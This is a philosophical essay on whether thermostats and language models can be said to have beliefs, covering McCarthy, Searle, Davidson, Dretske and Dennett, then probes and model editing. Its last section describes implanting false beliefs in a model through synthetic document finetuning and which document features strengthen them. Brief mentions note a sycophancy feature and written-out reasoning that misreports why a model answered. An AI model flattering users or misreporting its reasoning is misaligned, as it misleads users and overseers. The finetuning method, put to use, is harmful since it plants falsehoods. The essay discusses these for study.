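Moving the charger distinguished two models that a year of observation could not. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments of this kind to define an agent, roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently and it had a chance to find this out. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. A method that considers only what a system does might mistake the rock for an agent, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

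Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

Suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and give it enough trials to notice. Choosing left is now the better option, so a mouse that wants the cheese will switch. It will also switch if we leave the ice alone and usually put the cheese on the left.

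We can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake by giving it the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The method needs a list of variables and the results of experiments on each of them, including experiments that change how one variable depends on another. From these it draws a diagram of which variables respond to which, and labels some as decisions and others as the things those decisions aim at. Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions. One is that agents choose the best policy after every change, which real mice don't do. When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the method also assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

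The choice of variables affects the result here too. If we leave out the cheese, the method will lead us to conclude that the mouse wants to be on the right. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the same mouse can also count as an agent or not, depending on whether we draw the ice and the cheese's location as adjustable mechanisms or as ordinary parts of the diagram. They prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that MEG may not be reliable in new situations, and that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might help distinguish a system's true goal from one that only fits its behaviour so far.

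By this definition, the thermostat on its own isn't an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room when it receives the signal for heat, an existing thermostat would keep sending that signal as the room got colder. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by trial and error, once the training has stopped.

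McCarthy ascribed a goal to the thermostat without ascribing the belief that the furnace warms the room. Swapping the heater in effect tests for that belief, because a system that acted on it would change its signals once it discovered that the belief was false. The thermostat doesn't, which supports McCarthy's refusal to ascribe this fourth belief. But the test also seems to weaken the case for ascribing the goal, because the thermostat doesn't select its signals for their effect on the room.

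A system may also fail the test because it never found out about the change. We can rule this out for a mouse by giving it more trials. If a system can't learn, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the goal or only the means of discovering how to reach it. The definition counts both as failures, which seems stricter than how we judge people. If a man boards his usual train because nobody told him it now goes somewhere else, we still say he wants to get home.

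*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it "functional agency". "Functional" here means that the definition concerns what a system does and leaves open whether the system has any experience.

### Useful, legitimate or both

A goal model that predicts better than plainer alternatives is clearly useful in McCarthy's sense. MacDermott and colleagues follow Dennett in holding that this is also what justifies ascribing mental states. But McCarthy's condition of legitimacy requires comparing the machine with a person, which these calculations don't do.

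A mental description can be legitimate even when a plainer one predicts behavior better. If neuroscientists found a short formula that was better than "Tom wants to go to Boston" at predicting which way he would walk, Tom would still want to go there.

Beating the plainer description is also not enough to justify the mental one. Orseau and colleagues discuss the part of AlphaGo that proposes a move directly from the position on the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so the comparison favors the goal description. But if we reversed the rules so that the player with less territory won, a person who wanted to win would start giving territory away as soon as she heard. The network, with its numbers fixed, would keep playing as before and lose.

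*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) gives two conditions for agency and treats them as essentially equivalent. The first is that it is useful to describe the system as having beliefs and goals, and the second is that the system adapts robustly, across many environments, to achieve coherent goals. The network suggests that a system can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Anyone playing against it by the normal rules would find it useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and would have to change the game to discover that it doesn't adapt robustly.

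We can learn more about legitimacy from experiments that change the effects of actions than from a likelihood ratio, because we can run the experiments on people too. If having the same information means sharing a pattern of causes and effects, each experiment checks one connection in the pattern. Someone who wants to get home will take another street if the usual one is closed, go to the new address if she has moved, and press a different button if the lift's buttons are wired the wrong way round. We can block the vacuum cleaner's corridor, move its charger and reverse its steering. If it copes with the first two changes but drives in circles after the third, we know which connection is missing. McCarthy doesn't say whether it would still be legitimate to say that the vacuum cleaner wants to reach the charger.

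## Whether the words mean the same of a machine as of a person

Someone could accept the result of every experiment on the vacuum cleaner and still deny that it wants to reach its charger. They might say that "wants" is only a metaphor when we apply it to a machine, and that blocking corridors or reversing the steering can't make a metaphor literally true. If they are right, the word never expresses the same information about a machine as about a person, so every ascription to a machine fails McCarthy's test, however useful it is.

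### Searle's starting fact

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, denies that thermostats have beliefs. His main target is what he calls strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, but he also quotes McCarthy's claim that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He rejects that claim without argument, asserting that the study of the mind starts with facts such as that "humans have beliefs, while thermostats, telephones, and adding machines don't", and that any theory that denies this must be false.

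Searle argues that McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs would, if true, be fatal to strong AI as a science of the mind. Such a science should explain how things with minds differ from things without them. If McCarthy is right, "the mind is everywhere", and strong AI can't explain how a mind differs from a liver.

McCarthy has a good answer to this. By his criteria, a stone has no beliefs, so the mind wouldn't be everywhere. A theory that attributes three beliefs to a thermostat can also explain how people differ from it, since people have general beliefs, beliefs about beliefs and much else. Biologists say that bacteria and people are both alive, and can still study what is special about people.

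Searle's starting fact is harder to rebut, because he gives no argument for it that McCarthy could attack. One critic suggested that science might overturn it, as it overturned the idea that tables are solid. Searle replied that physicists had discovered something new about tables, whereas we already know all the relevant facts about thermostats. This seems right, since nobody expects to find something inside a thermostat that settles whether it has beliefs.

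He also asks readers to think for a minute about what it would take for this "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. Those beliefs would need propositional content, which is what someone believes, and conditions of satisfaction, which are what would make the belief true. They would also need a direction of fit, which means that a belief should change if it doesn't match the world. With a desire, the world should change instead.

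McCarthy's description of the thermostat supplies all of these. The thermostat's state at 19 degrees has the content "The room is too cold", and it is true if the room is too cold. When the room warms up, this state changes to match the room. When the room doesn't match the thermostat's goal, the furnace heats the room until it does. Searle would object that we supplied the content ourselves.

The thermostat clearly lacks the other features on his list. Real beliefs, he says, can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and dogmatic, rational or superstitious. He doesn't say how many of these a believer must be capable of. A woman who lost the ability to feel nervous would surely still have beliefs, so nervousness seems to be a feature of the believers we know rather than a condition for belief. Strength is easier to build into a machine. If a controller had two thermometers and responded more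 cautiously when they disagreed, we would have some reason to say that it believed less strongly that the room was cold. The possibility of being rational or superstitious matters more, because it implies that a believer responds to evidence, well or badly, while a thermostat responds only to the temperature of its strip.

### Intrinsic and as-if intentionality

Philosophers say that a state has intentionality when it is about something. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, while a headache isn't about anything. Searle thinks we say a door "knows when to open" because tools serve our purposes and we find it natural to describe them in terms of those purposes.

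Replying to commentators on his article, Searle drew a distinction to explain what he thought was McCarthy's mistake. If someone says that Jimmy Carter believes he can win the election, she ascribes an actual mental state to Carter, which Searle calls intrinsic intentionality. If she says that the German sentence "Es regnet" means that it is raining, she is describing what German speakers mean by it, not ascribing a mental state to the sentence. Searle calls this an observer-relative ascription, and says that ascriptions of belief to thermostats are observer-relative too.

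A thermostat isn't much like a sentence, though. German speakers could agree to use "Es regnet" ("It's raining") to mean that it's snowing, without changing the written words. But we can't make a thermostat respond to snow just by agreeing that it does. Its strip bends with the temperature and starts the furnace even when nobody is home.

Searle's later book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) distinguishes derived intentionality from as-if intentionality. A sentence has derived intentionality because it does mean something, though only through its users. But a man who says his lawn is thirsty means only that it behaves in some ways as if it were thirsty, not that it has a state about water. Searle doesn't count this as-if intentionality as a kind of intentionality at all, so on his view a thermostat doesn't really have beliefs, just as the lawn isn't really thirsty.

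Even if he is right, we still need to distinguish good as-if ascriptions from bad ones. "The cash machine thinks I have no money" and "This terminal hates me" are both as-if ascriptions by his standard, but only the first helps the user. McCarthy's criteria could guide that choice, and he sometimes comes close to presenting them this way. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* he writes that we needn't say that a cash machine thinks the account is empty, but that its designers made it act as if it did, and the customer should treat it accordingly. He adds that the mental qualities of present machines are not the same as ours.

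Searle argues that a person has intentionality, which the thermostat lacks, and that it is a biological product of the brain, as milk is a product of lactation. He allows that other materials might produce it too, and calls this an empirical question, but he doesn't say how to test for it. He thinks we find it natural to ascribe mental states to dogs, roughly, because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and can see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves.

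The point about making sense of behaviour is close to McCarthy's condition. Searle, however, says that we would stop ascribing intentionality to a robot if we could explain its behaviour without it, especially if we knew that the robot ran a formal program. The same standard could leave people without beliefs too. Searle avoids this result by presupposing that people have mental states, as physicists presuppose that there are physical objects. But then he treats people and robots differently from the start, so we can't use his standard to judge whether that difference is justified.

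### What McCarthy's reply answers

McCarthy's reply to Searle's article appeared in the same issue of the journal. In his draft of the reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy says that Searle misunderstood him. McCarthy says he ascribes beliefs only where doing so is the best way to express what someone knows, which excludes telephones and light switches.

In his example, a child fools the thermostat with a candle. She might also fool her brother into thinking it is bedtime by putting the clock forward. She can conclude that both will act as they would if the false belief were true, and that each trick will fail if he looks at another clock or she takes the candle away. But she can also expect her brother to be cross and to check the clock more carefully the next day, which she would be wrong to expect of the thermostat.

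This is evidence that "fool" and "think" express some of the same information in both cases. It doesn't show that the child is using the words literally, because a metaphor can also be informative. If someone calls a lawyer a shark, we learn something about how she will negotiate.

McCarthy's other argument is that a formal theory of belief must cover simple cases as well as interesting ones, just as the number system includes 0 and 1. He considered avoiding the controversy by starting with machines that nobody could understand without ascribing thoughts to them. In a draft of his magazine article, McCarthy (1983) explains that he didn't because it would be like starting the number system with two, on the grounds that someone with only one thing doesn't need to count it.

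The comparison is apt because some mathematicians did start the numbers at two. Euclid defined a number as a multitude of units, which excludes one. A Greek arguing as Searle does could have said that the study of numbers begins with the fact that one isn't a number, and that any theory which denies this is false. Mathematicians eventually preferred the wider concept because it made their theory simpler. With 0 included, for example, they can subtract 5 from 5 without a special rule.

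McCarthy needs to show a similar benefit for belief. He can point out that the principle of rationality applies to the thermostat unchanged, and that a rule excluding thermostats would add a complication. But arithmetic was already a successful theory when mathematicians extended it, whereas McCarthy had a list of criteria that he admitted were vague. In 1983 he wrote that we understand human mental processes "only slightly better than a fish understands swimming". The analogy with arithmetic shows that a fact we start from can give way to a better theory, but it doesn't show that McCarthy had a better theory of belief.

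The reply is stronger on the complaint that strong AI couldn't be a science of the mind. McCarthy says a program that understands isn't a theory of understanding, any more than a man who understands is one. At most it illustrates a theory. In the same way, he can ascribe beliefs to a thermostat without claiming that it explains how people think.

Searle (1984) later claimed to refute McCarthy's view in a radio lecture, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*. He describes a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules about the shapes of the characters. The person runs the program without understanding Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. McCarthy replies that we shouldn't confuse the person with the process he carries out, which may understand Chinese even though the person doesn't.

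Searle's Chinese room argument hardly affects the thermostat, whether or not the argument is right. An ordinary thermostat contains a metal strip and no program. Searle says in the lecture that we can describe anything as running a program, even a pen, whose program is "Stay there". But McCarthy ascribes beliefs to the thermostat because of how its states depend on the room's temperature and affect the furnace, not because of any such program.

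Searle complains that McCarthy asks us to accept that thermostats have beliefs "in exactly the same sense" as our spouses and children do. McCarthy doesn't answer this complaint about the word "same" in his reply. He gives conditions under which we may *usefully* ascribe beliefs, but doesn't mention his own condition of legitimacy, which was the part of his proposal that compared machines with people.

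### Davidson on other beliefs and on error

Davidson's objection is stricter than Searle's, because it applies to dogs too. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a different tree. We would naturally say the dog believes the cat went up the oak. But Davidson thinks that to have a belief about a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, and have leaves or needles. No single one of these is essential, but without a good many of them we would have no reason to say the dog was thinking about a tree.

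The view that nobody can have a belief without having many others is a form of holism. It implies that no system can have exactly three beliefs. Davidson would say that if the thermostat has no other beliefs about rooms, nothing makes its state a belief about a room.

In 1979 McCarthy refused to discuss objections that a machine must also do some further thing X. He gives a reason in another draft of the magazine article (McCarthy 1983). He says that if we put most of the qualities of the human mind into our definition of a mind, we would conclude that present machines have no minds, and we would lose the benefit of our intuitive psychology in understanding them.

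This is a good reason not to set a single test for having a mind, but Davidson's requirement concerns only belief, and he connects it with what beliefs are about. McCarthy can reply that he never credited the thermostat with the concept of a room, and that its state is about the room because the room's temperature causes the state and the furnace changes that temperature in response. This reply explains content by connections with the world alone, whereas Davidson also requires connections with other beliefs. When we say that a woman believes the room is too cold, we imply that her belief has both kinds of connection.

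Davidson also holds that a believer must grasp that beliefs can be mistaken. In his example, retold on the personal blog Notes from the Wired, a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson thinks that to be surprised, the man must notice the difference between what he believed and how things are, which requires the concept of a belief. He concludes that nobody can have beliefs without that concept, and he adds that the concept requires language.

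A thermostat can have a false belief and later correct it, yet have no record of the mistake. If a child holds a candle under a thermostat in a cold room, it believes that the room is too hot. When she takes the candle away and its metal strip cools, it correctly believes that the room is too cold, but nothing in it records that its earlier belief was false.

The improved heating system that McCarthy imagined, which would call for help if the water kept flowing, would come a little closer to surprise. One of its states would depend on a difference between what it expected and what happened. Davidson would still say that this isn't surprise, because the system could call for help without having any idea of what a belief is.

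Davidson argues that a creature's thoughts have definite content only if it interacts with another creature, so that both respond to the same thing and to each other. In *Davidson's Master Argument*, the philosopher Adina Roskies points out that such a creature might manage with a weaker concept of belief than the robust one Davidson has in mind. It might be enough, for example, to keep track of where another animal will look for food, including when it will look in the wrong place. Machines could meet a condition like this more easily.

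Davidson's standard also conflicts with what Searle takes to be plain facts about who has beliefs, although the two critics agree about thermostats. Searle finds it completely natural to ascribe mental states to dogs, but Davidson denies that dogs have beliefs in his sense. If contradicting such facts makes a theory false, Searle should reject Davidson's theory as well as McCarthy's.

### Mistakes for the user and mistakes for the machine

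The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a system could have beliefs without knowing what a belief is, but that it must be able to misrepresent things. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), he starts from the fact that some signs can't be false. Red spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. If she has an allergy instead, the spots never meant measles. But a doctor can believe that she has measles when she doesn't, so a belief must be more than a state that correlates with the facts.

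Dretske argues that a fuel gauge reading "full" when the tank is empty misrepresents the fuel level only because people, who care about fuel, have given the gauge the function of indicating it. The needle responds to the current in a wire, and it may indicate that current correctly even when the tank is empty.

The same is true of McCarthy's electric blanket when its control is on a cold window sill. The control responds correctly to the temperature of the sill. Its response is a mistake about the room only because the person using the blanket wants a comfortable bed and will wake up too hot.

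In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske uses learning to explain how a state can misrepresent something for the system itself. Suppose a bird eats a striped caterpillar, finds it disgusting, and then avoids striped caterpillars. The state that stripes cause in the bird now controls its behaviour because stripes went with a bad taste. If the bird later refuses a harmless striped caterpillar, it misses a meal and is mistaken by a standard that comes from its own history. A thermostat's metal strip also controls the furnace because its bending goes with temperature, but an engineer connected them for that reason, so the standard is the engineer's.

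Some machines learn, however. A heating controller could start with ten sensors, try them all, and keep using whichever best predicted when people would turn the dial. The connection between sensor and furnace would come from the controller's own history. But someone else would still have decided that it should predict what people do with the dial.

An example in Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) raises the same problem for a learning system. A bank's program, SmartCredit, gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550, and she asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank explains that the programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, repeatedly comparing its output with scores that human assessors had given. With different training data, the same program could have evaluated people's political affiliation instead. SmartCredit's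 history therefore helps to explain what its scores are about, but the assessors supplied the standard for counting a score as a mistake.

Dennett thought that people are in much the same position as machines. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) he describes a vending machine that accepts American quarters. It is moved to Panama and used to accept a local coin that works in it just as a quarter does. Accepting this coin would be a mistake in the United States, but in Panama it is what the owner wants, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett argues that our own states also get their functions from outside, because natural selection favored them for what they did for our ancestors. In his view, nobody has the kind of intentionality that Searle calls intrinsic.

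Dretske could accept that natural selection gave the bird its dislike of certain tastes and still say that the bird has something at stake. It can starve if it makes too many mistakes, while the vending machine loses nothing when it accepts a worthless coin. It isn't clear that this difference should affect whether a system has beliefs. We could give a robot a battery that runs down whenever the robot misjudges the way to its charger. The robot would then need to judge correctly to keep running, but its internal states might track the charger's location no better than before.

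Dretske's approach and McCarthy's also differ in practice. Suppose that one heating controller acquired its connections by learning, that an engineer copied them into a second, and that the two are now physically identical and can no longer learn. According to Dretske, only the first could have beliefs of its own. McCarthy's criteria concern a machine's states, surroundings and behaviour, so under them both controllers have the same beliefs. Saying that a controller thinks the room is warm explains why a bedroom is cold equally well in either case. Dretske's distinction matters when explaining why the controller came to use a particular sensor.

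### Dennett on degrees and real patterns

In 1971 Dennett avoided saying whether a chess computer really has beliefs. But in *True Believers* (1981) he writes that to be a true believer is just to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent. He excludes objects such as lecterns. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this wouldn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its being a heavy object.

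Dennett first ascribes about half a dozen beliefs to a thermostat, including that it should turn on the boiler if it wants the room to be warmer. This is roughly the fourth belief that McCarthy left out. But Dennett then says this is too much, since a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same device could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. From the device alone, we can say only that it believes something is too high or too low.

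Suppose we give a thermostat eyes to see whether people are shivering, a way to order fuel, and enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. The more we add, the harder it becomes to use the thermostat for anything other than heating a building. If we secretly connected it to a water tank, its sources of information would conflict, and it could respond to the conflict. Dennett concludes that fewer interpretations fit a system as its connections with the world multiply. There is no particular moment at which it stops being a mere thermostat and starts really representing the world.

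This account is attractive because it explains why the other critics are partly right. Davidson is right that three states are too few to settle what they are about, but a web of beliefs can grow gradually, and its content can become more definite as it does. The account also fits the reading of McCarthy's test that takes "the same information" to mean a similar pattern of causes and effects, which makes sameness a matter of degree. The drawback is that the test no longer gives a simple yes or no. Dennett can call the thermostat a very poor example of a believer without denying that it is one.

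Searle would object that this makes belief depend on the observer. Dennett denies it. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, including each movement of the fingers and lips with which a stockbroker orders shares. But if they had no idea of beliefs and desires, they wouldn't see that she could have placed the same order with many different movements, with the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks they would be missing something that is really there.

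*Real Patterns* (1991) makes the idea more precise. For Dennett, there is a real pattern in some data if there is a way to describe the data that is shorter than listing them item by item, even if nobody has noticed it. Suppose we record once a minute for 1,000 minutes whether a furnace is on, which takes 1,000 bits to list. Suppose we also have a record of the room's temperature, and a rule based on temperature correctly predicts whether the furnace is on for all but 10 of the minutes. Locating each exception takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the rule takes 200 bits to state, the whole description takes about 200 + 10 × 10 = 300 bits, which saves about 700 bits no matter who is looking. If the rule were wrong half the time, listing the exceptions this way would take 500 × 10 = 5,000 bits, and it would be shorter to list the data.

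But a pattern can be objective without being a pattern of belief. In the example, "The furnace comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21" describes the pattern without mentioning beliefs. A light switch and the current in its wire form a real pattern too. So Dennett can answer the charge that ascriptions of belief depend only on the observer, but he still has to explain why some real patterns should be called "belief".

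Dennett also allows that two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour. One might use a simple set of beliefs and tolerate many exceptions, while the other uses a more complicated set with fewer exceptions. If both descriptions are efficient enough, Dennett thinks no further fact settles which is right. McCarthy's rule would count only the beliefs that the two descriptions share.

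### Facts about machines and the meaning of "belief"

We can tell whether a disagreement is about the machine or about a word by asking whether it would persist if both sides knew everything about the machine. Searle and McCarthy both know how a thermostat works, and they would agree on what it does when someone lights a candle near it. Their disagreement about whether it has beliefs is therefore about what the word "belief" requires.

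The same is true of much of the dispute with Davidson and Dretske. An engineer can find out whether a heating system draws conclusions, detects its own mistakes or learned to use its sensors. But whether a state counts as a belief if the system can't do these things depends on what we mean by "belief". If an engineer added learning and error detection one at a time, the four philosophers and McCarthy might agree about every change but start using the word at different points.

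Questions about meaning aren't always trivial. Mathematicians had good reasons to count 1 as a number, and someone could similarly argue that a wider concept of belief makes a better theory. But a speaker can't decide for her listeners what "believes" means. If a listener assumes that anything with beliefs can respond to argument, he will wrongly conclude from "The thermostat believes the room is too cold" that the thermostat can too, even if the speaker used the word in a wider sense. Whether he learns the same thing from this sentence as he would from a similar one about a person depends partly on what he takes "believes" to imply.

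Two of the disagreements are about facts that nobody knows how to check. Searle claims that only something with the causal powers of a brain can have intrinsic intentionality. He says this claim is partly empirical, but he gives no way to detect those powers apart from the mental states they are supposed to produce. He also claims that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional ones. If that capacity is part of what we mean by "belief", we can't say whether a machine has beliefs without knowing whether it is conscious, and we can't learn that from any of McCarthy's criteria.

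## Applying the tests to language models

Unlike a thermostat, a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) produces sentences such as "I believe the museum is closed on Mondays" and "I'd love to help". These would be good evidence of a belief and a want if a person said them, but they are weaker evidence from a language model because of how it produces text.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates how probable each possible next token is. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the model calculates these probabilities. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through many layers. Some layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and others combine it and add what the model learned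 in training. In "Michael Jordan plays", for example, information about "Michael" moves to the position of "Jordan", where later layers combine the two and retrieve the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. That fact then moves to the position of "plays", and the model predicts "basketball". Activations are the numbers passing through the layers, and weights are the fixed numbers that govern the calculation.

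Engineers first adjust the model's weights until it is good at predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it written by people. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that human raters like. People often report what they believe and want in the original text, so a model that had only learned to continue it would still write "I believe". The later training favours answers that sound helpful, which may be enough to explain "I'd love to help". Like the name "UNDERSTAND" in McDermott's example, the word "believe" in a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that the chatbot believes something, because the word may only reflect how people write.

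The sentences may still have some value as evidence. Children also learn to say "I believe" from other people, and we take them at their word once we see that the phrase is connected with what they expect and do. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, however, argues that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that meaning requires, though people can still acquire true beliefs from what the models produce. If so, a model makes no assertions, and McCarthy's criterion of sincere communication doesn't apply to it, but his other criteria still do, as they do to a thermostat.

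### What has the belief?

Maya tells a chatbot that she is vegetarian. Ten minutes later she asks for a soup recipe, and it suggests leek and potato with vegetable stock. "It knows I don't eat meat," she tells a friend. Before we can check whether she is right, we have to decide what "it" refers to.

"It" is probably not the trained network. The same weights produce answers for many other people, and they don't change when Maya types. Someone else who asks for soup may well get chicken soup. "It" is also unlikely to be a particular computer, because one in New York may process Maya's first message and one in Texas her second, and each may be handling other conversations too.

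The philosopher David Chalmers concludes in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a thread, which is bound to a single conversation and its memory. If the company moves Maya from a fast model to a slower one halfway through a conversation, she is still talking to the same thread. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation. On their view, Maya would have talked to two virtual instances.

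The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because only the written record connects one step of the conversation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also uses stored results from processing every earlier token. In Llama 3 70B, which they say is at least 20 times smaller than the leading systems, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

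That is a lot of information, but we can't infer from the number of connections that any of them resembles a memory or an intention. Birch could also point out that the same model could recompute all the stored results from the written record. This is useful for McCarthy's purposes, though, because his belief predicate B(s,p) needs a state s, and for a given network we can take s to be the text of the conversation so far. If the company switches models, we need a new predicate, though perhaps a very similar one.

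Another candidate is the character the model plays. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan describes models as role-playing, sometimes as a distribution of characters at once rather than a single fixed one. By default a chatbot plays a helpful assistant, but Maya could ask it to play a butcher who despises vegetables.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) compares this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. We can predict much of the game by ascribing beliefs and wants to the queen, but Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind, because we can explain the game more simply with only the two players' minds than by adding two more for their characters. They think a chatbot's character, which emerges from the interaction between the user and one or more models,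 is different because we can't predict the conversation efficiently without ascribing mental states to the character. They contrast it with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway talks to in the film *Cast Away*, because we don't need to ascribe thoughts to Wilson to predict anything.

This argument relies on Dennett's view that a pattern which supports efficient prediction is enough for having beliefs, and Keeling and Street say they are only arguing that it is plausible. The argument also depends on there being no "Roberta" behind the character, with wants of her own that would better explain its behaviour.

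Different beliefs can have different bearers. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates lasting beliefs, which a network would encode in its weights, from judgments active at a given moment, which it would encode in its activations. If a model treats Paris as the capital of France in nearly every conversation, we can ascribe that belief to the network. The belief that Maya is vegetarian belongs to her conversation. If the butcher insists that everyone needs meat, but the chatbot's next recipe for Maya still has none, then only the belief that everyone needs meat belongs to the butcher.

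### Three ways to read off a belief

Taking Maya's conversation as the system, we can write at least three belief predicates for it.

| Predicate | The system believes that Maya is vegetarian if |
|---|---|
| What it says | It answers "yes" when she asks whether she is vegetarian |
| What a probe reads | A classifier applied to its activations gives the result "vegetarian" |
| What it acts on | It leaves meat out of her recipes and shopping orders without a reminder |

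What a chatbot says can conflict with what it does. Suppose it says that Maya, its user, is vegetarian and then recommends a soup made with chicken stock. It may not be acting on what it says, or it may believe that she is vegetarian but also falsely believe that vegetarians eat chicken stock. If Maya asks whether vegetarians eat chicken stock and it answers correctly, the second explanation becomes much less likely.

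A model's output is the easiest evidence to collect. Chalmers suggests that if a model gives the same wrong answer however we ask, it probably has a false belief, but if its answer changes with the wording, it has no stable belief. He compares the second case to people who half believe something. He also cites evidence that the reasoning a model writes out before it answers is often an inaccurate account of why it gave that answer, which limits what we can learn from it.

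A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. The usual kind multiplies each activation x by a number w and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + b.

To build a probe for Maya's case, researchers would collect conversations with vegetarians and meat-eaters and adjust the w's and b until the vegetarians' conversations scored higher. The probe could easily learn to detect just the word "vegetarian", so they should also try it on someone who writes "My sister is vegetarian, but I eat anything".

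Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network that plays the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. The researchers then changed the activations so that a probe read "white" instead of "black" for one square, and the network made moves that suited a white tile there. This is much better evidence than the probe's reading alone. Chalmers distinguishes the information a state carries, which depends on what causes it, from the way the system uses the state. A probe checks only the information, so checking the use takes an intervention. If McCarthy's "same information" means a shared pattern of causes and effects, we need both a probe and an intervention to test for it.

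Researchers usually train probes on cases where they know the right answer, which leaves it unclear whether a probe detects what the model takes to be true or what is true. McCarthy wants a belief predicate to ascribe false beliefs where they fit, so the informative cases are those where the model is mistaken. If someone has misled the chatbot about Maya's diet, a good probe should detect what the chatbot mistakenly takes her diet to be.

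It is also easy to attribute richer content to a model than the evidence supports. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people. They labelled it "sycophancy", but Chalmers points out that someone can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

### Two sets of standards

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for counting a representation inside a model as a belief. These standards, summarised in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, overlap with McCarthy's criteria.

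| Standard | What it requires | Closest of McCarthy's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs | Reasonable change, but only loosely |
| Coherence | It fits logically with the system's other representations | Consistency and obvious consequences |
| Uniformity | The same kind of representation occurs across different subjects | None |
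| Use | It typically helps to produce the system's output | Rational action |

A car-park barrier with a dirty sensor could meet the accuracy requirement, because we wouldn't expect the barrier to be right when a sensor fails. This is so even though the requirement looks stricter than anything McCarthy asked for.

The greater difference is over uniformity. McCarthy sets no condition on how a machine stores its beliefs, so the chatbot could encode Maya's diet in one way and the capital of France in another. Herrmann and Levinstein require one kind of internal state that plays the same role whatever the belief is about. This requirement is useful for building a general lie detector, but it seems too strict as a condition on belief, since we don't know whether human brains would meet it. McCarthy also has criteria for economy, sincere communication and beliefs about oneself, which Herrmann and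 Levinstein's four standards don't include.

An experiment described by Chalmers shows how a model can meet part of the coherence standard. Meng and colleagues edited an early language model, GPT-J, so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower. But such models don't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also doesn't treat "cheese" and its French translation "fromage" as the same concept.

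A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would surely handle both sentences. The edited model meets McCarthy's criterion of obvious consequences in only one direction, so saying "it believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would mislead anyone who relied on the other. It would be more cautious to say that the model now gives Rome as the tower's location.

### Giving a model a false belief

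Researchers can also implant a false belief in a model by training. In synthetic document finetuning, they have a language model write many documents that treat a false statement as true, then train a model on them. Beckmann and Butlin cite *Believe It or Not* (2025), which uses this method, to support the view that models can form something like beliefs.

One of its experiments tested which features of the documents matter. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the background story, supported the false fact only vaguely, or contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents, focusing on different features. Making the documents consistent and stating the fact directly helped more than making them realistic. The apparent credibility of the source mattered little, but replacing technical language with everyday language weakened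 the belief somewhat, especially in a test that showed the model very technical text.

The result about sources bears directly on the comparison with people. If we hear that a woman has read something and now believes it, we usually infer that she found the source at least fairly trustworthy. We can't infer this about the model. A belief implanted by training might meet McCarthy's criterion of reasonable change, since it comes in as a communication of sorts, but a careful reader would give less weight to a dubious communication. (People also absorb claims from sources they don't trust, so the difference may be one of degree.)

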